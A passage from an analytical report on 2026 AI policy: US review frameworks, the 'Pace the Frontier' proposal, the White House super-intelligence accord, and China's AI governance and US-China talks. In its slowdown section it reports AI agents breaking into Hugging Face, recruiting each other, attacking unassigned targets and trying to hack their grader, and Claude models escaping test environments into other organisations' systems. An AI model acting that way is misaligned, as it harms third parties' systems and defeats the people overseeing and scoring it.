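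So the critics are right that this was licensing in practice, at least for the few most capable models, but the word makes it sound more orderly than it was. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic had itself said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It objected only to how Lutnick had used that power.

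Sacks can claim to have predicted this in May, but the pressure came through export controls, which Trump could have used whether or not he signed the order. Signing it on 21 May would not have prevented the June crisis. With the same 60 days, the agencies would have had until 20 July, almost six weeks after Fable's release.

While officials worked under a two-month deadline to write tests for the most capable models in the world, the government was losing many of the people who understood those models and might have made the system more predictable. Krishnan planned to leave the White House by the end of June. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was also leaving, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise. Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, had held technical meetings during the June crisis but resigned in July after three months in the job. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s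 head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reports that nobody gave a reason.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, close to its deadline, and declined to publish it. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold and a hostile state could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Those reasons do not apply to the review procedure. Unless it is published, outsiders cannot tell how long a review may last, who may become a trusted partner, or whether officials held OpenAI and Anthropic to the same standard.

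## Company chiefs ask for a slowdown, September to December 2026

Trump's officials had designed their August review framework around one danger, people using AI models to attack computers. By then, AI agents had already attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei cited one of these attacks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. On 29 September, he and the leaders of five other companies signed a safety accord at the White House that did not include a slowdown.

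### The attack on Hugging Face

A group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a later analysis found one agent had recruited others. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader" that was meant to evaluate their performance.

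The attempt on the grader is close to what people who fear loss of control had predicted. A developer who rewards a system for high marks gives it a reason to target whatever assigns them. In this case the result was a break-in at another company, which did little damage and hurt nobody.

Other companies had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. In the week before the essay, the press reported an earlier attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents (Hendrix, 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*). That same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's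 lives.

Hendrix also lists headlines from those days about a different problem, people misusing AI. Anthropic had said that Iran used its model to target American warships, and that the company had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons. These reports made the week feel like a crisis, but they are only weak support for a slowdown, since the models involved already existed.

### The case for pacing

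Amodei points to the Hugging Face attack and to AI's growing part in building its successors, which he says has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same bad goals could have done catastrophic damage, and that more capable swarms are coming quickly. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

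That forecast is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that companies will not fix their agents' goals, and that defenders will not improve much, while the agents get stronger. Amodei presents it as a worry and gives no calculation. But he does give a date, which nobody could do for Obama's committee, so officials will know between March and September 2027 whether he was roughly right.

He is more persuasive on why extra time would be useful now but would not have been in 2023. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can observe this behavior and test remedies. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use AI.

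Amodei's plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company. They would come from an outside body such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. They would have much the same access as employees, and would examine both finished models and how the company trains them, check that it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and he called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. The next step would be common limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress among companies in democracies, followed by an attempt to reach terms with authoritarian governments.

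The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. Outsiders would find it especially hard to check. Amodei writes that progress "will still seem fast" under his plan, so they couldn't tell from a steady run of new products whether companies had slowed down.

Anthropic's own record with outside evaluators is already imperfect, as Liam Byrne's complaint to Andy Burnham about redacted evidence showed.

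### Who else wanted to slow down

Others had used the phrase before Amodei. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of a slowdown, because nobody then had the technical means or the institutions to carry one out, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Many signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors and had asked for something similar two months before Amodei's essay, which made the essay harder for officials to dismiss as marketing.

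The other company chiefs did not go as far as Amodei. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his old view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he made no promise. In May he had been among the people who telephoned Trump before the president cancelled an order on testing. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had also just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, at some cost to the company. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), a collection of expert assessments from the Atlantic Council, refers to "new commitments" from these leaders. That description fits Amodei's promise to admit evaluators, but not Altman's statement that OpenAI was considering a slowdown.

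Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and thought this was why the industry should not regulate itself. Anthropic was then telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. At the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Leicht and Singer (2026) began *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* with the problem that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

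The sharpest objection was to the request for legal help. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so Amodei's second step needs the government's cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's appeal for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because training a new model is very expensive, and an agreement to do it less often would save every member money while protecting whichever company was ahead, at that point probably Anthropic. A narrow exemption, under which companies could agree on safety tests and delays but not on prices or customers, would remove some of this worry, but a regulator would still have to be able to tell whether companies were delaying for safety or for profit.

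### "A hoax"

Trump was unmoved. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting by a site hostile to him, reports that he dismissed warnings of extinction as a "hoax". He also used the argument about a race. Scott Kupor, an official whom Trump soon put in charge of AI policy work, said "We need to win" and that Trump's instructions were to let nothing hold up innovation and to keep America ahead.

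The Wall Street Journal found that his senior officials, by contrast, had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails (article carried in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026)). Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), citing the New York Times, adds that they were privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. The frequency of the meetings suggests that they did not consider the concerns a hoax. But they may have been more worried about banks and jobs than about extinction, in which case they were closer to the president than this contrast suggests.

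David Sacks, who still advised Trump from outside the government, replied that companies worried about their speed could slow themselves down.

He was partly right, because a company can do some useful things alone. OpenAI could have kept its agents away from Hugging Face without anyone else's consent. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. No competitor forced them to dismiss those warnings. Amodei's evaluators and the delay to Astra are further examples of what a company can do alone.

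But the companies were making a claim about the frontier as a whole, and there the reply fails. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the next one and stops work for a year. After two months the second company draws level, and the frontier moves on without the leader. A twelve-month sacrifice has bought the world two months. Going at half speed does no better. The second company then catches up after four months, by which time the leader has made two months' progress, so the delay is again two months. In general, one company can delay the frontier by no more than its lead:

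delay = the length of its pause or its lead over the next company, whichever is shorter.

Sacks had argued in August 2025 that the top models were about equally good and that companies kept overtaking one another. If so, leads are short, and a company that slows down alone loses its position and achieves almost nothing. That is hard to reconcile with his view that slowing alone is enough.

The July statement is more carefully worded than some of its supporters' arguments. It refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which makes slowing difficult but not impossible. The pressure is partly financial. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Altman said he would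 put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently thought public shareholders would make such decisions harder.

If every American company slowed down and no Chinese one did, the delay could be no longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he also says the United States can pace development without losing its lead. Both can be true only if China also slows down or something else, such as the chip controls, holds it back. His plan therefore depends more on its last and hardest step than he admits when he says the steps need not come strictly in order.

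### How the accord reached Trump

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that in the autumn Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent still wanted some oversight and Sacks still wanted none, as in the spring. The Pentagon's Emil Michael now agreed with Sacks and was wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. He had earlier wanted to keep models like Mythos from China, but that did not mean he wanted American companies to build them more slowly.

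Neither side seems to have come up with the proposal that Trump adopted. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces it to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. One source told her that Zuckerberg had started thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before the signing. If that is correct, the pact went from idea to signing in nine days at most.

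The speed suggests that the text came from outside the usual process, in which departments comment on each other's drafts. The rest is less certain, because Gold's source for the dinner is anonymous and anyone close to Meta would want the company to get credit for a settlement the president was proud of. Zuckerberg did have access to Trump, whom he had also called in May before the president cancelled the order.

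A similar accord might have happened without Zuckerberg. Governments ask for voluntary promises when they want to be seen acting but do not want a law, and Biden had collected eight from seven companies in July 2023. Trump disliked regulation, congressional elections were five weeks away, and the news about AI was bad. Zuckerberg probably influenced the accord's form and timing more than the decision to have one.

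Kingdon's idea of a policy window largely fits these weeks. Amodei did much of what a policy entrepreneur does, writing the proposal and rallying support for it while the incidents were fresh. But somebody else then brought a different proposal that suited what the president already believed. Amodei, whom Basu calls a bogeyman of Trump's movement, was badly placed to compete.

### What the companies signed

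Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

As Mascellino sets it out, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

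1. Internal controls watch what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
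4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them either way.

The accord's sentence about hacking most clearly reflects the summer's incidents. By signing the accord, Trump, who called the danger a hoax, endorsed a document that treats one form of it as an ordinary engineering problem. The sentence is also the closest the accord comes to addressing loss of control, which his June order left out.

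| Subject | What Amodei had asked for | What he signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside each company, with continuing access like an employee's | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Compulsion | Governments require this of every frontier company | None; a law may follow one day |
| Speed | Common limits on unchecked progress | No limit |
| Cooperation between companies | Limits agreed with government support, where the law is an obstacle | Regular meetings on standards and good practice |
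| Other countries | An attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

Amodei got a weaker version of his first step and almost nothing of the other two. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks was satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The employees who signed the July statement had called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, and they did not get it either.

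The accord creates no legal duty. Trump compared it to a constitution, called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Speaking at the White House, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That aim is reasonable, but a company can reassure the public without making its technology safer.

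None of the accord's four layers includes a report to the government, although in 2023 the companies promised Biden that they would share information about risks with governments. Under the accord, engineers report problems to the auditors, the auditors report them to the board, and the company decides whether to tell the government. Officials can still learn about a model through the Commerce Department's separate voluntary reviews, which by October had covered top models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

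A listed company checks its accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But accountants work to published rules about what counts as a profit, while there is no agreed test of whether a model is aligned. An AI auditor will therefore have to judge the controls against standards that the companies are still writing.

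On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He adopted the term without its usual meaning, whereas Weiss's account of slow influence would suggest that officials pick up a field's vocabulary and later its concerns. Campaigners who ask for a ban on superintelligence must now explain to American officials that they do not mean all AI software, such as the programs the tax office uses.

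### Two offices and one testing centre

It was unclear which part of the government would follow up the accord. Power over AI had been split all year between the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, and OSTP, the White House science office, under Michael Kratsios. Commerce has the legal powers, and runs export controls and the centre that tests AI models. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking who described OSTP as a shop of "thinkers". OSTP is closer to the president and led the writing of the 2025 action plan.

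The rivalry between Kratsios and Lutnick was visible at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. Kratsios ran the first day and interviewed Musk, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis by video. Lutnick ran the second, and told Axios he had invited interesting people "but only in person". One source said Musk would have come in person if there had been better coordination. Another said Musk had always wanted to appear by video. Kratsios also asked Musk about data centres, a subject officials had planned to avoid before the elections. Kratsios said, "We're one team," and a White House spokesperson called the story of a split "fake news".

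The awkwardness came from decisions that nobody had made. Officials were still debating what should replace Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips, and were considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could have given the accord's auditors common rules and somebody to report to. Sacks told the G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

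The testing centre, CAISI, was caught between the two offices. That autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him six months earlier. That was around April, the month of Mythos, so the arrangement may owe more to that emergency than to the September quarrel. But Commerce also had reason to present a loss of control over the centre as an invitation.

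In November the Associated Press found that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the AP's story, which ran as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISSI's reporting line is not necessarily sinister. Jade Leung worked for Britain's AISI and the prime minister's office at the same time, which helped research findings reach the prime minister. But outsiders can see more of AISI's work. Its staff publish their measurements, and when its directors warned Burnham in November, they released a technical explanation with the letter. If a minister had softened their findings, other researchers could have noticed. CAISSI's staff answer informally to an office whose task is to promote American AI,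 and they publish nothing that anyone could compare with what the president hears. There is therefore no way to check whether somebody has changed a result, though there is no evidence that anyone has.

### The spy chief and the task force

At the start of October Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that this put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. Clayton is a lawyer who, in Trump's first term, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The accord relies on company boards, and he has spent more of his career on boards and disclosure than on spying.

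Trump also set up a task force on "super intelligence" and gave it 120 days to advise him. Kupor, one of its chairs, runs the government's personnel office. Like Trump's earlier adviser Sriram Krishnan, he used to be a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Curi expected Clayton to hold the group together, as he does with the intelligence agencies. Kupor planned to start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries. He said the group would not write a "Ph.D. dissertation", and thought it might end up dividing AI regulation among existing agencies.

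He defends the lack of new law by arguing that rules based on what people know today would soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations supports his argument, since within three years it missed most of Anthropic's models. But Congress could avoid this problem by telling an agency to keep the number up to date, as Biden told the Commerce Department to do, instead of writing a fixed number into a statute.

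Kupor and other officials also believe that securities law gives the accord more force than it seems to have. They don't explain in detail, but the mechanism is familiar. If a company tells investors that independent auditors have checked its safety controls, and its directors know that the controls have failed, shareholders can sue and the regulator can investigate. Directors who receive the auditors' reports will find it hard to claim they didn't know. This could make boards more careful. But the law protects investors from being misled about a company's shares, and does not help a hospital whose records an AI agent has destroyed. A company that tells investors frankly about a danger is also largely safe from such lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus already warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

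The task force has until around the beginning of February 2027. Before half that time had passed, Wiles, the official who had done most to bring AI policy together, was no longer chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, from December, calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who had directed the work of all the departments involved. By 20 November, Stephen Miller, better known for his work on immigration, had succeeded her.

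Wiles had listened to Amodei in April, when other officials refused to deal with him. Bessent remains at the Treasury, but he has lost his main ally close to the president, while Sacks can still reach the president by phone.

Cairncross resigned next, in November, so that Trump could get a successor confirmed before Democrats take over the Senate in January, according to Axios. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relays a different account, in which Miller pushed him out for lacking the credentials, though both accounts may be true. His departure removed one of the two White House officials to whom CAISSI's staff were supposed to report. Sabin (2026) writes in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that threats from AI were mounting at the time.

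Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director of the White House cyber office, but Clayton replaced her within days. He is running the office while she seeks the Senate's approval for the permanent job, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Clayton also leads the intelligence agencies and AI policy, so a company chief with a warning for the White House can take it to him.

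Amodei's second step has made the least progress. In early December Pachocki and Kaplan, who had both signed the July statement, still favoured different ways of measuring how a model improves. The companies cannot agree on how fast models should improve until they agree on what to measure.

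## China's leadership: study sessions, scientists and foreign talks

Dario Amodei's plan for slowing down ends with an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. The plan's chances depend on what a few people in Beijing believe about AI, and outsiders know much less about how those people hear arguments than about Trump's telephone calls. Members of the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, do not tell reporters who persuaded Xi Jinping to drop a policy. The public record consists mainly of carefully worded official summaries, the writings of a few professors, and foreigners' accounts of their talks with Chinese officials.

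### How a professor reaches the Politburo

The Politburo holds a study session on one subject roughly every six weeks. An invited expert lectures, the members discuss the lecture, and Xi gives a speech, according to a translator's note in CSET's English edition of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At least on paper, few scientists anywhere have better access to their country's leaders than these experts do.

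The party manages that access closely, according to ChinaTalk. Party staff choose the lecturer, work with him until the text suits the leader's priorities, and hold up to three rehearsals. A professor who took part in 2013 said preparation took more than three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the sessions usually settle and broadcast Xi's views and seldom introduce new policy. Weiss would have called this using research as ammunition. An argument could still reach officials during the preparation, because party staff have to read the drafts and someone has to decide that the subject merits months of preparation.

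Internal reports are probably a more common route. Universities, think tanks and state media write confidential memos for the leadership, and a leader who likes one may write an instruction in the margin for officials to carry out. Outsiders cannot tell whether Xi has ever received a memo containing the argument about loss of control. Some scientists also reach the leadership through state laboratories. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which ChinaTalk describes as associated with the military. He also sat on the expert committee that advised on China's 2017 AI plan.

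Tan, a computer scientist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the frankest lecture on record to the standing committee of the National People's Congress in late 2018. In the lecture, which appears in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan described a "devil camp" of people who think AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could cause a third world war. Elon Musk had said both things in public. Tan also summarised a report on the malicious use of AI that Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others had published that February. A state think tank's paper from the same period, translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)*, cites the Asilomar Principles, a list of research and safety principles that Musk and Stephen Hawking supported. Chinese officials were therefore hearing Western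 arguments within about a year of their publication, though Tan presented the alarming one as the view of one camp.

Geopolitechs' *China's top lawmakers had a lecture on AI* translates a later lecture to the same legislators. Tan had described a debate, but this speaker went through the rules that Chinese ministries had issued since 2021 on algorithms, faked media and generative AI.

### The sessions of 2018 and 2025

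The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI. The table draws on Xinhua's summaries of both, using the translation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) for the earlier one.

| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen | Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision |
| Recent events | The 2017 development plan | DeepSeek's success; more than two years of American chip controls |
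| Main message | Master the core technologies and use AI throughout the economy | Become self-reliant in chips and software; concentrate on applications |
| Xi on risk | Analyse and prevent "potential risks"; keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; write laws faster; set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response; the same three adjectives |
| Xi on other countries | Competition in science and technology | AI as an "international public good"; help for developing countries; global rules |

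Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of their comments, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the 2025 speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns yet and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, pointed out that high-level documents usually give safety a sentence or two, while the summary of this speech gave it a paragraph. They added that Xi had named no particular technology or danger. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The summary does not mention large language models, agents or AGI.

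The word "unprecedented" is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xi also spoke of an "unprecedented opportunity" in the same sentence and may have chosen the word for the risks partly to balance the phrase. One of the six paragraphs reporting his speech covered risk. Four days later he visited a Shanghai incubator for more than 100 AI firms and urged the city to take the lead, according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025).

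His list of measures is better evidence, because officials now have to build what it calls for. ChinaTalk thinks it echoes papers that the new China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to Britain's AISI, handed out at the Paris summit in February. They proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten humanity. If ChinaTalk is right, a phrase written by people who worry about extinction reached Xi within three months. But Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised that February. Chinese officials also talk about early warning and emergency response when they plan for floods and epidemics, so the wording is too common to identify its source. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, works on both AI safety and emergency management. He has lectured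 at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management.

Analysts disagree about what the choice of lecturers shows. ChinaTalk compares Gao and Zheng to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, eminent scientists who warn about advanced AI, because Gao helped write a paper on the security risks of AGI and Zheng has said that technology has at times caused "disasters for humanity". But Gao's paper came out in 2021, three years after his lecture, so it does not show what he told the Politburo. Toner thought the choice of Zheng, an older specialist from outside the areas that were booming, suggested that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest models. Neither lecture is public. The party evidently does not avoid scientists who mention danger, but nobody has shown that it picks them for that reason.

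### "Always under human control"

The leadership began writing about the risks of advanced AI two years before Zheng's lecture. In April 2023 the Politburo asked for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks, although the Chinese term it used can also mean general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. On 30 May Xi chaired a meeting on national security that discussed AI together with "political security", meaning the party's hold on power. American scientists and executives issued their one-sentence warning about extinction the same day, too late to have put AI on Xi's agenda, although Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) says the meeting followed the warning.

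In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative. It asked that AI always remain under human control and that governments test systems according to their level of risk. It also objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' AI development, a complaint about American chip controls. Chinese statements for foreign audiences have addressed both AI safety and foreign restrictions ever since.

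The Third Plenum of July 2024, a party meeting that set out several hundred reforms, promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation Wagner and Zhou quote. The promise comes in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines and cybersecurity. The plenum also called for better control of generative AI, in a separate passage on managing online opinion. In spring 2025 ChinaTalk judged that the oversight promise had not yet produced anything substantial.

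Below the leadership, the language was much blunter. In September 2024 a standards committee that works with the Cyberspace Administration published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control, which is close to Bostrom's argument. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and discussed ways to cut off a system in an emergency. Neither version is binding, but Chinese standards often lead to binding rules.

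Xi seems to have picked up some of this vocabulary. The second version sorts risks by whether they are inherent in the technology, come from its use, or follow indirectly from its use. In July 2026, Xi asked his audience in Shanghai to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). That phrase is more unusual than "early warning", and the committee used the categories first, so his speechwriters may well have read its work. The phrase doesn't show whether he has thought about self-copying machines. He again asked for AI to stay under human control, then immediately opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which in Chinese diplomacy usually refers to export controls.

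Xi was opening a conference at which China celebrated a new international body, the world AI cooperation organisation. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan for winning the AI race. A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives its aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the United Nations, though the UN's secretary-general attended the ceremony and praised the organisation. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and offered 30 of them an AI weather-warning system, which are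 useful but have little to do with keeping advanced AI under control.

### Scientists who talk to foreigners

Andrew Yao is the best-known Chinese scientist to warn about advanced AI. He teaches at Tsinghua and has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is a leading member of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and called for "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. Xi wrote Yao a warm letter that June praising his teaching and research, but the letter does not show that Xi agrees with his views on AI risk.

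The standards committee published its warning about AI systems copying themselves six months after the Beijing meeting. The meeting could have influenced the warning, but American companies had already promised Biden in 2023 that they would test for self-copying, and the idea is older than that.

The background to Xi's phrase about a public good is better documented. Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", and participants in the International Dialogues, including Xue, used the expression at their meeting in Venice in September 2024. Seven months later, Xi told the Politburo that AI was an "international public good". Singer thinks Xi borrowed the phrase directly from statements like the Venice one.

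ChinaTalk finds it plausible that Xi took the term "public good" from the scientists, but notes two differences. The scientists meant that preventing an AI disaster protects everybody, whereas Xi meant that the benefits of AI could enrich everybody. He also said "international" where they had said "global", and "international" could refer to benefits that China shares with the countries it chooses. Chinese diplomats had for years called the Belt and Road, the country's overseas building programme, an international public good, so Xi may not have taken the term from the scientists.

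Track 2 talks can continue when governments are not speaking to each other. Participants can also discuss proposals that an official would have to reject in public, without embarrassing anyone. In a series organised by Brookings and Tsinghua, American and Chinese former officials and scholars began discussing AI in weapons in 2019. Because the talks are private, it is hard to find out what they achieved.

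### Talks between governments

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met for a day in Geneva the following May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council helped lead the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

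Biden's one result came in Lima in November 2024, when he and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already taken that position in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Neither side had to give anything up, since neither is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can inspect the other's command systems. Still, it was the first time Xi had agreed to a specific limit on the use of AI.

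Under Trump, discussion of AI moved to the trade negotiators. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, whose interest in AI grew out of his worry about banks, discussed it with vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (eNCA, 2026) reports that they talked about a channel for AI concerns, and *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent saying that they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing", which Trump had visited in May. He Lifeng is far more senior than the official China sent to Geneva. He sits on the Politburo, which heard Zheng's lecture, and can take an American argument to Xi himself.

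Later that week Xi visited Washington, where the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump continued to dismiss the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

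In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

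Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, a much broader subject than nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target would violate the first version but probably not the second. The difference matters to the US government because such weapons were part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

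Xi's reported words were more general. According to Xinhua's Russian account of the meeting, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), he said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent the risks of AI and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit he opposed global rules for AI. That same week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, in Miami.

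Each side suspects the other's motives for talking. Many Americans see China's language on safety as a tactic to slow down the United States while it leads in AI. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said over the summer that Washington wanted an AI dialogue because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

### Does Beijing mean it?

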